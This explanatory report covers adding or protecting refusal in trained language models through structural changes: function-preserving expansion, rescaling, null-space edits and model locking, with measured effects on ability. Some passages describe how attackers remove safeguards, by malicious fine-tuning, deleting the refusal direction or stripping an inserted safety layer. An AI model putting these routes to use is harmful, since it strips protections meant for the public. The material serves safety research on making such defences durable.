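# Adding safety properties to trained models by changing their architecture

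## What would it mean to add safety to a finished model without retraining it?

The behaviour of a large language model such as Llama or Qwen depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Safety here mostly means that the model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a robbery or a cyberattack, and still helps with everything else. Developers normally train the model further to make it refuse. A smaller body of research tries to create or protect this behaviour by altering the finished model directly. Researchers compute new values for some weights by formula, or they insert, rescale or replace layers so that the model still computes what it did before.

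The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run, alter or retrain. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can switch off any filter shipped with such a model, and that a developer who later finds a hazard cannot recall copies already downloaded. The model's safety properties therefore need to be part of the network itself.

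### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. The stack usually has from 12 to more than 100 blocks (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

Each block has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for every token it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, then mixes in a weighted sum of what they carry. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W₁ into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to get back to the original width:

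MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. Before a part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. In most current models this happens only to the copy that the part reads, so the stream itself stays unnormalised, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains. With h for the stream as it enters a block:

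h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the parts below have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this sum as the basis for taking a model's computation apart piece by piece. The sum also makes structural changes possible, because a new part that writes zero leaves the stream unchanged.

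Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream along which a model's activations (the vectors it computes while it runs) differ on average between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Shifting the activations along this refusal direction makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

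### How refusal gets into the weights

During training the model predicts the next token, and a loss measures how improbable it rated the correct one. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Fine-tuning means running this procedure on an already trained model with new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The low-rank adapter, LoRA, is very common and uses fewer computing resources. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes with W + BA.

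Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on a mixture of ordinary questions paired with answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mixture with only about 5% refusal pairs was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Many developers then add direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

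This works, but it can weaken the model's other abilities. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave multilingual refusal training to several models, including the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which already had safety training. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, fell from 15.9% to 2.0% on their multilingual version of the HarmBench test. Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, rose from 4.5% to 14.1% after the supervised stage, and DPO brought it back to 5.3%. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 68.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 72.0% to 63.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The team suspects that the quality of its general instruction data explains part of the loss in maths, so refusal training may not always reduce accuracy this much. Still, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026),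 in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found none that combined refusal spread over many components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusal

A bigger reason to look for alternatives is that later training weakens a model's trained-in refusal, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

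In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. Most were short LoRA runs of 200 steps on 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instruction data, and 53% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Larger models were less affected. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% in the runs that weakened its refusals. Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as maths problems or medical exam questions, mostly did little damage.

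Cao and colleagues also used probes to examine what fine-tuning had changed inside the models. They trained these simple linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's activations, then froze them and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated the two classes almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer begins, the weakened models kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in models whose refusal had held. The weakened models therefore still encode whether a request is harmful, but they refuse harmful requests less often. This is encouraging for repairing refusal with a small intervention, because the information the repair needs is still there. However, the probes show only correlation, not causation, and Cao and colleagues leave it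 to future work to test whether such an intervention can restore refusal.

The size of the effect is much less settled than its existence. For example, Cao and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K barely changed refusal, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model after LoRA training on the same dataset. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that their GSM8K-trained Llama-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

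Safety scores also vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' runs that differed only in the random seed, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama several times with identical data and settings and got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. The automatic judges also make errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found models so overfitted to multiple-choice questions that they answered harmful requests with a single letter, and a widely used safety classifier marked many of those answers unsafe. A gap of a few points between single runs of two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

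The content of the new data seems to matter more than the mechanics of updating weights. When Fraser and colleagues trained the small Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than with human-written answers. The closed model GPT-4o-mini even became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to safeguards the company runs behind the scenes. An open-weight model running on someone else's computer doesn't have those safeguards.

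### Why an unchanged function adds no refusal

Structural changes promise to avoid the losses of retraining because many of them are function-preserving: the altered network gives the same output as the original for every input, exactly or within a stated error. But this guarantee works against the purpose. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes the attack success rate over a set H of harmful requests as

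ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[the judge labels the model's answer to x unsafe], summed over x in H

This formula depends on the weights only through the model's answers. If the altered model gives the same answers, every term of the sum stays the same, and so does any other score computed from outputs. The altered model refuses the same requests as the original and can be tricked in the same ways, so strictly preserving the function adds no safety by itself.

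That argument rests on three assumptions: that the outputs match on every input, that they will keep matching, and that safety depends only on what the model outputs today. If we drop any one of these assumptions, the conclusion no longer follows.

**Conditional preservation** requires outputs to stay the same on some set of inputs, such as harmless requests, and lets them change elsewhere. Its success depends on how well the method can tell the two kinds of input apart from inside the network. The probes of Cao and colleagues did so nearly perfectly on their own test requests, but partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On harmless requests written to look harmful, the same probes were weaker even in the original models, scoring between 0.67 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. A model edited to rely on such a signal will sometimes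 refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or miss a politely worded attack.

A researcher can insert new parts that initially leave the model's output unchanged, then train only those parts to produce refusals while the original weights stay frozen. Training therefore starts from a model with all its abilities intact, but this does not guarantee how the model will behave afterwards. The refusal behavior comes from the training data, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

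**A change to a finished model can leave its behaviour alone but alter how it responds to later training.** Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and gradient descent can then change their outputs by different amounts. Take a toy network with two weights and output a·b·x. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs for every x. One small gradient step changes the product ab by roughly −ηg(a² + b²), where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to ab. Since a² + b² is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, the same learning rate changes the second network's output about fifty times as much. Model locking tries to use this effect to make retraining harder. An attacker could get around it in the toy network by choosing a smaller learning rate, and whether real locks can be bypassed as easily is an empirical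 question. A lock also doesn't add refusals, because it can only protect behaviour the model already has.

### Capability retention, strength and durability

Three measures are enough to compare such different methods. Capability retention is how much of the original model's measured ability remains after the change. Strength is how much the safety property changes the model's behaviour when first added. For refusal, strength is the fall in attack success rate, considered alongside over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe by attack success rate alone. Durability is how much of that strength remains after a later change to the model.

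These measures trade off against each other, so reporting only one can mislead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a LoRA update after training to preserve the model's safety. For Llama-8B trained on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy to 49.7%. Another version, selected for accuracy, kept 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers. The method's effect on accuracy can therefore look severe or slight, depending on which version is reported.

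Durability needs the most care because it depends on who changes the model later. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering. An accidental tamperer is a developer who adapts a model to a harmless use and unintentionally weakens its refusals. A malicious tamperer wants to remove the refusals, has the weights, and can choose the data, learning rate and number of training steps to do so. They can also use a known method that requires no training, which is to delete the refusal direction from the weights, or they can look for an inserted safety layer and remove it.

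TamperBench simulates a determined attacker by trying 40 settings of each attack on each model and keeping the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%. All 21 open-weight models tested, including five with defences trained in, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

CRL, one of those defences, helped against harmless fine-tuning but not against malicious tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, a Llama-3-8B chat model averaged 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. A company worried about its own customers' fine-tuning might want CRL, but it would do nothing against someone set on removing the safeguard. TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about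 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format.

Even among malicious attacks, the result depends on how much training and harmful data the attacker uses. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every configuration of the defences they tuned still ended at 0.82 or higher. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only aim to make removal harder. By their count, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

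## How can a network be changed without changing its output?

Most methods for doing this come from research on cheaper training. Researchers wanted to grow a small trained network into a larger one without losing what it had learned. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, stated the requirement that later work follows. If f is the original network with weights θ, the new network g needs weights θ′ such that

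g(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x

### Adding neurons

A hidden neuron computes σ(w·x) from its incoming weights w, where σ is the activation function. It passes the result on through its outgoing weights u, so it contributes uσ(w·x) to the next layer. Net2Net widens a layer by making r copies of a neuron, all with the same incoming weights, and dividing the outgoing weights by r:

r · (u/r)σ(w·x) = uσ(w·x)

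This works for any activation function that is applied to each neuron separately. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2018) does the same with whole layers, replacing one layer with N parallel copies and dividing each copy's output by N.

*LEMON* (2023) points out that exact copies with equal outgoing weights receive equal gradients, so they keep computing identical values throughout training. The larger network therefore can't do anything new. Chen and colleagues add a little random noise to the copies, but this preserves the output only approximately. Splitting the outgoing weights unevenly, such as one third and two thirds, also gives the copies different gradients and preserves the output exactly.

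New neurons don't have to be copies. Suppose a network multiplies by W₁ and then by W₂, with no activation function between them. Give the new neurons incoming weights U and outgoing weights V. The widened network computes

W₂W₁ + VU

so its output stays the same if VU = 0. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, set one of the two matrices to zero and fill the other with random numbers. With an activation function in between, it matters which one is zero. V = 0 always works, because the network multiplies whatever the new neurons compute by zero. U = 0 works only if σ(0) = 0, which is true of ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) but not of the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero.

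*Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) preserves the output without using zeros. It adds neurons in pairs that are identical except for their outgoing weights, V and −V, so their contributions cancel. The opposite signs also give the two neurons opposite gradients, so training soon separates them.

### Adding layers

Net2Net deepens a network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix I. The network then computes σ(Iσ(v)) instead of σ(v), so to keep the output the same, the method needs an activation function for which σ(σ(v)) = σ(v). ReLU has this property, but the sigmoid and tanh do not.

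Wei and colleagues generalise this. Ignoring activation functions, any matrix G can give way to two matrices whose product is G:

F₂F₁ = G

They call this the network morphism equation, and the inserted layer only has to be wide enough for such a product to exist. To deal with the activation function, they give the new layer a blend of σ and a straight line:

σₐ(z) = (1 − a)σ(z) + az

The blend starts at a = 1, where it has no effect, and later training can adjust a. Wei and colleagues also prefer matrices full of non-zero numbers to an identity matrix, which is mostly zeros. In a small test on handwritten digits, they inserted a layer into a network with 92% accuracy and trained it further. Accuracy rose to 97% with their method and 94% with Net2Net.

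### Branches that start at zero

Transformers make deepening easier, because a new part that adds zero to the residual stream changes nothing, whatever activation function it contains. For a new part B with a scalar gate α:

h_next = h + αB(h)

*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026) compares two ways to start such a branch at zero. One sets the gate α to zero. The other fixes α at 1 and sets the last matrix of each working part in B to zero. Lok used both to grow a transformer from 12 blocks (253 million parameters) to 48 blocks (857 million). On a held-out batch of text, the largest difference between the old and new models' raw token scores was 0.00.

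*LLaMA Pro* (2024) inserts copies of a Llama model's own blocks, sets the output matrices of their attention and MLP parts to zero, and then trains only the new blocks. ControlNet, the method in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), connects a trainable copy of a block to the frozen original in an image generator through layers whose weights start at zero. LoRA also leaves the output unchanged at first, because its update BA normally starts with B at zero and A random.

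A branch whose last matrix C starts at zero outputs zero but can still learn. Let u be the vector that C receives and e the gradient of the loss with respect to the branch's output Cu. The gradient for C is euᵀ, which is usually not zero even when C is. The gradient passed back to the earlier weights is Cᵀe, which is zero until C changes. Training therefore changes C first and the earlier weights afterwards. If both of LoRA's matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero and the adapter never learns, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains.

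Starting the branch at zero relies on the stream itself staying unnormalised. In older designs such as the original BERT, the block instead computes Norm(h + B(h)). If B(h) is zero, the block outputs Norm(h), which generally differs from h, so zeroing the branch isn't enough to preserve the network's output.

### Widening a whole transformer

*Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves that six ways of enlarging a transformer leave its output exactly unchanged. Developers can combine these methods, each of which requires some new weights to start at zero and lets the other new weights take any value.

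| What grows | New weights that start at zero | Correction to existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inner width of the MLP | Those leading out of the new neurons | None |
| Number of attention heads | Those leading out of the new heads | None |
| Width of each head's output | Those leading out of the new coordinates | None |
| Width of keys and queries, from d to d′ | Those producing the new key coordinates | Multiply key weights by √(d′/d) |
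| Width of the residual stream, from n to n′ | All those writing to the new coordinates | Multiply normalisation gains by √(n/n′) |
| Number of layers | Output weights of the new attention and MLP, and the MLP's output bias | None |

Attention computes its relevance scores by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector and dividing by √d, where d is their width. Adding key coordinates that equal zero doesn't change the dot product, but the divisor grows to √d′, where d′ is the new width. Multiplying the existing key weights by √(d′/d) restores the original scores.

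A similar problem arises with RMSNorm, the normalisation step in most large language models, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain gᵢ:

Norm(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / √((1/n) Σ hⱼ²)

Suppose the stream is (3, 4). Its root mean square is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, so with a gain of 1 the first coordinate becomes 0.85. Padding the stream to (3, 4, 0, 0) leaves the sum of squares at 25, but the mean is now over four numbers, so the root mean square falls to 2.5 and the first coordinate becomes 1.2. Multiplying the gain by √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 brings it back to 0.85.

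Software usually adds a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. For the outputs to match exactly, that constant must also be multiplied by n/n′. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the vector's mean, and padding with zeros changes the mean as well. Gesmundo and Maile note that some earlier expansion methods only nearly preserve the network's function because of differences in LayerNorm.

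### Rewriting the weights a model already has

A network can also be changed without changing its size, because many different settings of its weights give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes that lead from one such setting to another. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer together with their weights.

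Rescaling is more useful for altering how a model trains. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a therefore changes nothing:

(u/a)·ReLU(aw·x) = u·ReLU(w·x)

Each neuron can have its own factor. The trick depends on the activation function scaling in proportion to its input, and many don't. SiLU, which is common in current language models, multiplies its input by a sigmoid s:

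SiLU(z) = z·s(z)

Scaling the input gives SiLU(az) = az·s(az), but the trick requires az·s(z). The two differ unless a = 1 or z = 0, because scaling the input also changes the sigmoid factor. For example, SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73, but SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 rather than 1.46.

Models such as Llama still allow rescaling, because their MLPs contain a second path. They use a gated design called SwiGLU, where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry:

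MLP(x) = W_d(SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

The activation function acts only on the gate W_g x. The other path, W_u x, is linear, so multiplying row j of W_u by a non-zero number c and dividing column j of W_d by c does not change the output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this symmetry when merging models. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the same symmetry for normalisation gains, where multiplying a gain by c is cancelled by dividing every weight applied to that coordinate after the normalisation by c.

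Where two matrices follow each other with nothing in between, the freedom is much greater. Any invertible matrix M can go between them, together with its inverse:

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

Attention contains such pairs. Each head multiplies the stream by a value matrix W_V and later by an output matrix W_O. Between the two, attention only takes weighted sums across tokens, so replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ preserves the head's output. Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so a change to one can also cancel a change to the other. But many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. M then has to commute with all those rotations, which rules out most choices of M.

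### Preserving only the chosen inputs

Adding refusals instead requires preserving the network's outputs on only some inputs. Zhao and colleagues define a correspondingly looser kind of symmetry, which preserves outputs on a given batch of data but not necessarily on other inputs.

Null-space projection is one way to build an edit that preserves a network's output on chosen requests. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. To add an edit Δ to a weight matrix W, a researcher runs the model on the requests to be protected, records the vector that reaches W at each token, and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix K. The edit leaves the outputs of W on those requests unchanged if ΔK = 0, which means that every recorded vector lies in the null space of Δ.

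An arbitrary Δ won't satisfy this, but a projector can correct it. If the columns of K are linearly independent, the projector is

P = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

(If they aren't, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Multiplying a vector by P removes everything that some combination of the recorded vectors could produce. Multiplying K itself by P therefore gives zero:

PK = K − K(KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀK = K − K = 0

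The researcher then adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ:

(W + ΔP)K = WK + ΔPK = WK

On the protected requests, every later layer receives the same inputs as before, so the model's final output is the same. A researcher can therefore edit several layers at once, using vectors recorded from the original model. The recordings have to cover the answer's tokens as well as the request's, because the model processes the earlier tokens of its answer to generate each new one.

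**Protecting more directions leaves fewer for the edit to use.** If a harmful request produces a vector v, the edit changes the output of W by ΔPv. P removes the part of v that lies in the span of the vectors recorded from harmless requests, so that part doesn't contribute to the change. In the worst case, the recorded vectors span every direction, which makes both P and the edit zero.

This problem arises in practice because a large collection of harmless text contains far more tokens than a layer has dimensions. The usual remedy is to protect only the directions in which the recorded vectors are large, as measured by the singular values of K, and to treat the rest as free. The output for a protected vector k then changes by ΔPk, which is small if little of k lies in the free directions. Preservation is therefore only approximate, and raising the cut-off for the singular values allows a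 stronger edit but preserves less of the harmless behaviour.

### A small network, worked through

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

y = 6h₁ + 2h₂

Let the input (2, 1) stand for a harmless request that the edit must protect, (0, 1) for a harmful request whose output the edit should lower, and (1, 0) for a harmless request that nobody thought to protect. For (2, 1) the neurons give 1 and 4, so y = 6 + 8 = 14. For (0, 1) they give 0 and 2, so y = 4. For (1, 0) they give 1 and 1, so y = 8.

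We can **widen** the network by copying the second neuron to make h₃ and splitting the outgoing weight of 2 equally between the two neurons. The output is now y = 6h₁ + h₂ + h₃, which gives 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 for (2, 1), 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 for (0, 1), and 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 for (1, 0).

**Rescaling.** The output stays the same if we double the first neuron's incoming weights, so that h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), and halve its outgoing weight to 3. For (2, 1), the first neuron now gives 2, and y = 3·2 + 4 + 4 = 14. For (0, 1), it still gives 0, and y = 4. For (1, 0), it gives 2, and y = 6 + 1 + 1 = 8.

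**Null-space edit.** The protected input produces the hidden vector k = (2, 4, 4). With only one protected vector, the projector is P = I − kkᵀ/(kᵀk), where kᵀk = 4 + 16 + 16 = 36. Without the projector, adding Δ = (0, −4.5, −4.5) to the output weights would lower the harmful output on (0, 1) by 18, but it would also lower the protected output by 36.

Since Δk = −36, the projected edit is

ΔP = Δ − (Δk/36)kᵀ = (0, −4.5, −4.5) + (2, 4, 4) = (2, −0.5, −0.5)

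The output weights become (5, 0.5, 0.5). For (2, 1), y = 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, as before. For (0, 1), y = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, down from 4.

| Network | Output weights | (2, 1), protected | (0, 1), harmful | (1, 0), unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 2 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Widened | 6, 1, 1 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Rescaled | 3, 1, 1 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 11 |

The harmful output fell by 2 instead of the intended 18. The projector removed eight ninths of the edit's effect because the harmful request's hidden vector, (0, 2, 2), points in nearly the same direction as (2, 4, 4). A larger Δ would lower the harmful output by the full 18, but it would also change the outputs for other unprotected inputs more.

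### What the guarantee leaves out

The proofs that these changes preserve the output assume exact arithmetic, but computers round weights to limited precision. Multiplying by a power of two is normally exact, because it changes only the stored exponent. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives a small example in which factors of 2 and 4 reduce the number of distinct values in two matrices from six to two without changing their product. Multiplying by a number such as 10 or √2 usually requires rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.4%. These errors are usually harmless, but when two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, they can change which one is chosen and therefore the rest of the answer.

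**Inputs outside the protected set.** In the worked network, the edit changed the output for the unprotected harmless input from 8 to 11, which was more than it changed the output for the harmful input. Null-space projection does protect some inputs that the researcher never recorded. For example, the input (4, 2) produces exactly twice the protected hidden vector, so its output stays at 28. But an ordinary request on an unfamiliar subject may produce a hidden vector with a large component outside the protected directions. The projection puts no useful limit on how much the edit changes the output for such a request, so only testing on new harmless requests can show how much ability the model has kept.

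Networks that give the same output for every input can differ after one training step. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) notes that a zero-initialised MLP starts to affect the output after a single update. The first three versions of the worked network also show this. They all give 14 for the input (2, 1). Suppose we train only their output weights for one step on that input, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss that falls by 1 for each unit that y rises. The original network's output rises to 14.17, the widened network's to 14.33 and the rescaled network's to 14.36.

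## Do the old abilities survive once the added parts are trained?

Even if all the original weights stay frozen, an exact match with the original model's outputs when the new parts are added (initial preservation) doesn't guarantee that the old abilities will remain after those parts are trained (lasting preservation). Training makes the output B(h) of a new block non-zero, so the next frozen layer f computes f(h + B(h)) instead of f(h).

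The drift can be very large. Lok added 36 blocks to a small transformer without changing its output, froze the original weights, and trained the new blocks on books and computer code. With the new blocks in place, the model lost most of its ability to predict its original Wikipedia text, and its perplexity on that text rose from 28 to 481. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 28 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 28 equally likely tokens.) Removing the new blocks would restore the original model exactly, because they all sit after the original stack.

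Matching the original model's function exactly at the start also doesn't reliably predict how well the larger model will learn. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) doubled the width of a model with 8 million parameters in several ways. Two of them reproduced the original function exactly, one by copying neurons and the other by leaving the new half inactive at first. Copying neurons was better in every 16-step run, but leaving the new half inactive at first was better in 128-step runs without random data order or dropout.

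### New blocks between frozen ones

*LLaMA Pro* reports much better retention than Lok found. Its team added one new block after every four in Llama-2-7B, which took the model from 32 blocks to 40, and trained only the new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and maths. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 13.1 to 28.7, and its MMLU score went from 46.9 to 47.9. CodeLLaMA, a version of the same model with all its weights trained on 500 billion tokens, reached 33.5 on HumanEval but only 31.1 on MMLU.

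The position of the new blocks matters a lot. In a smaller experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7B on legal text, then measured how well it spotted unfair contract terms and performed on five general language tests.

| Trained part | General tests, average | Unfair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new blocks, spread through the model | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks at the end | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Eight new blocks at the start | 29.4 | 0.8 |
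| LoRA | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| All weights | 55.0 | 70.6 |

Based on the scores in the main comparison, the original model averages 58.3 on the same five general tests. Adding new blocks at the start wrecked the model even though every original weight was frozen, probably because all the frozen layers above them received altered inputs. Blocks at the end did little damage but also learned less about law. Even with the best arrangement, the MMLU score fell to 41.7.

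### Training copies of existing neurons

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, widen the MLPs instead. They copy every neuron once, as in Net2Net, so the MLP starts as

MLP(x) = ½W₂σ(W₁x) + ½W₂σ(W₁x)

They freeze the first term and train the weights in the second. Expanding every layer adds new weights equal to about 60% of the original model's parameter count. The frozen term supplies only half of the original MLP's output, and the formula doesn't keep the other half fixed during training. Any evidence that the old abilities survive training is therefore experimental, since the formula doesn't prove it.

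The main experiments trained Gemma3-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on four new tasks: English–French translation, science questions, maths problems, and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They measured old ability with WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced the WinoGrande score to nearly zero. The expanded model learned the new tasks about as well or better, and its WinoGrande score stayed within about 2% of its starting value. Adila and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with four billion parameters.

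The collapse under ordinary fine-tuning probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected form. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found this kind of loss in a model trained on facts about invented people. After 150 steps of training on new people, its accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on half the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, so the model still had the facts but had stopped producing them when asked.

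WinoGrande alone is also a narrow measure of old ability, and Adila and colleagues don't compare their method with LoRA. They do have some evidence from inside the model. For a given task, they summed the average outputs of the attention heads that contributed most to it, and compared the resulting vector before and after training. On entailment, the vector's cosine similarity to the original was 0.95 for the expanded model and 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. On translation, the gap was smaller, at 0.76 against 0.58.

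Maths was harder to learn under these restrictions. A looser version, which also trains the original W₁ and freezes all of W₂, did better on maths problems, but its WinoGrande score gradually fell as the team expanded more layers.

**Adila and colleagues also tested additions that start at zero.** The old score dropped sharply as they added more layers, even though the original weights were frozen. This conflicts with the code and maths results in *LLaMA Pro*, but the models, data and learning rates differed, so the comparison doesn't show that copying is better in general.

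### Shielding the old computation

A stricter approach prevents the new parts from writing anything that the old layers read. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, widen the residual stream from x to a longer vector made up of x and new coordinates u. Each weight matrix W becomes a block matrix:

```
[ W    W₁₂ ] [ x ]     [ Wx   + W₁₂u ]
[ W₂₁  W₂₂ ] [ u ]  =  [ W₂₁x + W₂₂u ]
```

The block W₁₂ is the only route from the new coordinates to the old ones. If it is zero, the top row is just Wx, whatever values u, W₂₁ and W₂₂ take. The old coordinates therefore have the same values after the first layer as in the original model, and the same argument applies at every later layer. If W and W₁₂ both stay frozen, this remains true after any amount of training. The new coordinates can still depend on all the old ones through W₂₁.

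Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified network of linear layers with residual connections. A full transformer must also normalise the old coordinates separately, because otherwise the size of u would affect how much they shrink.

The idea was tested by training Llama-3.2-1B on Korean web text and comparing the old coordinates after the last layer with their original values. With W₁₂ frozen at zero, the values kept their original direction throughout training. In a version deepened in the style of LLaMA Pro, the values changed abruptly around step 1,000 and hardly recovered.

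Protecting the old coordinates still doesn't protect the model's answers. The final layer adds the scores that the new part gives each possible next token to the scores from the old part:

scores = W_out x + W′_out u

The new part can therefore change which token scores highest. Setting W′_out to zero as well would preserve the answers, but then none of the new weights would have any effect. Any method of this kind has to let the new part influence something, and where it does so largely determines how much the model learns and how much of its old ability it loses.

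The Korean results show the effect of this choice. The "strict" version kept W₁₂ at zero in every layer, while the looser version did so only in the three lowest of the 16 layers. The routed version compared the scores from the protected and adapted paths for each token and used the adapted scores where the two disagreed.

| Method | English tests, average | MMLU | Korean tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
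| Original model | 47.1 | 36.8 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.8 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| LoRA | 42.6 | 25.8 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA Pro | 44.6 | 34.4 | 55.8 |
| SCALE, strict | 46.1 | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| SCALE, looser | 46.2 | 35.2 | 55.1 |
| SCALE, routed | 46.5 | 36.3 | 55.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA learned the most Korean, but they lowered MMLU scores almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The strict version lost only about one point in English but gained only two points in Korean, a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that freezing W₁₂ at zero limits what the model can learn.

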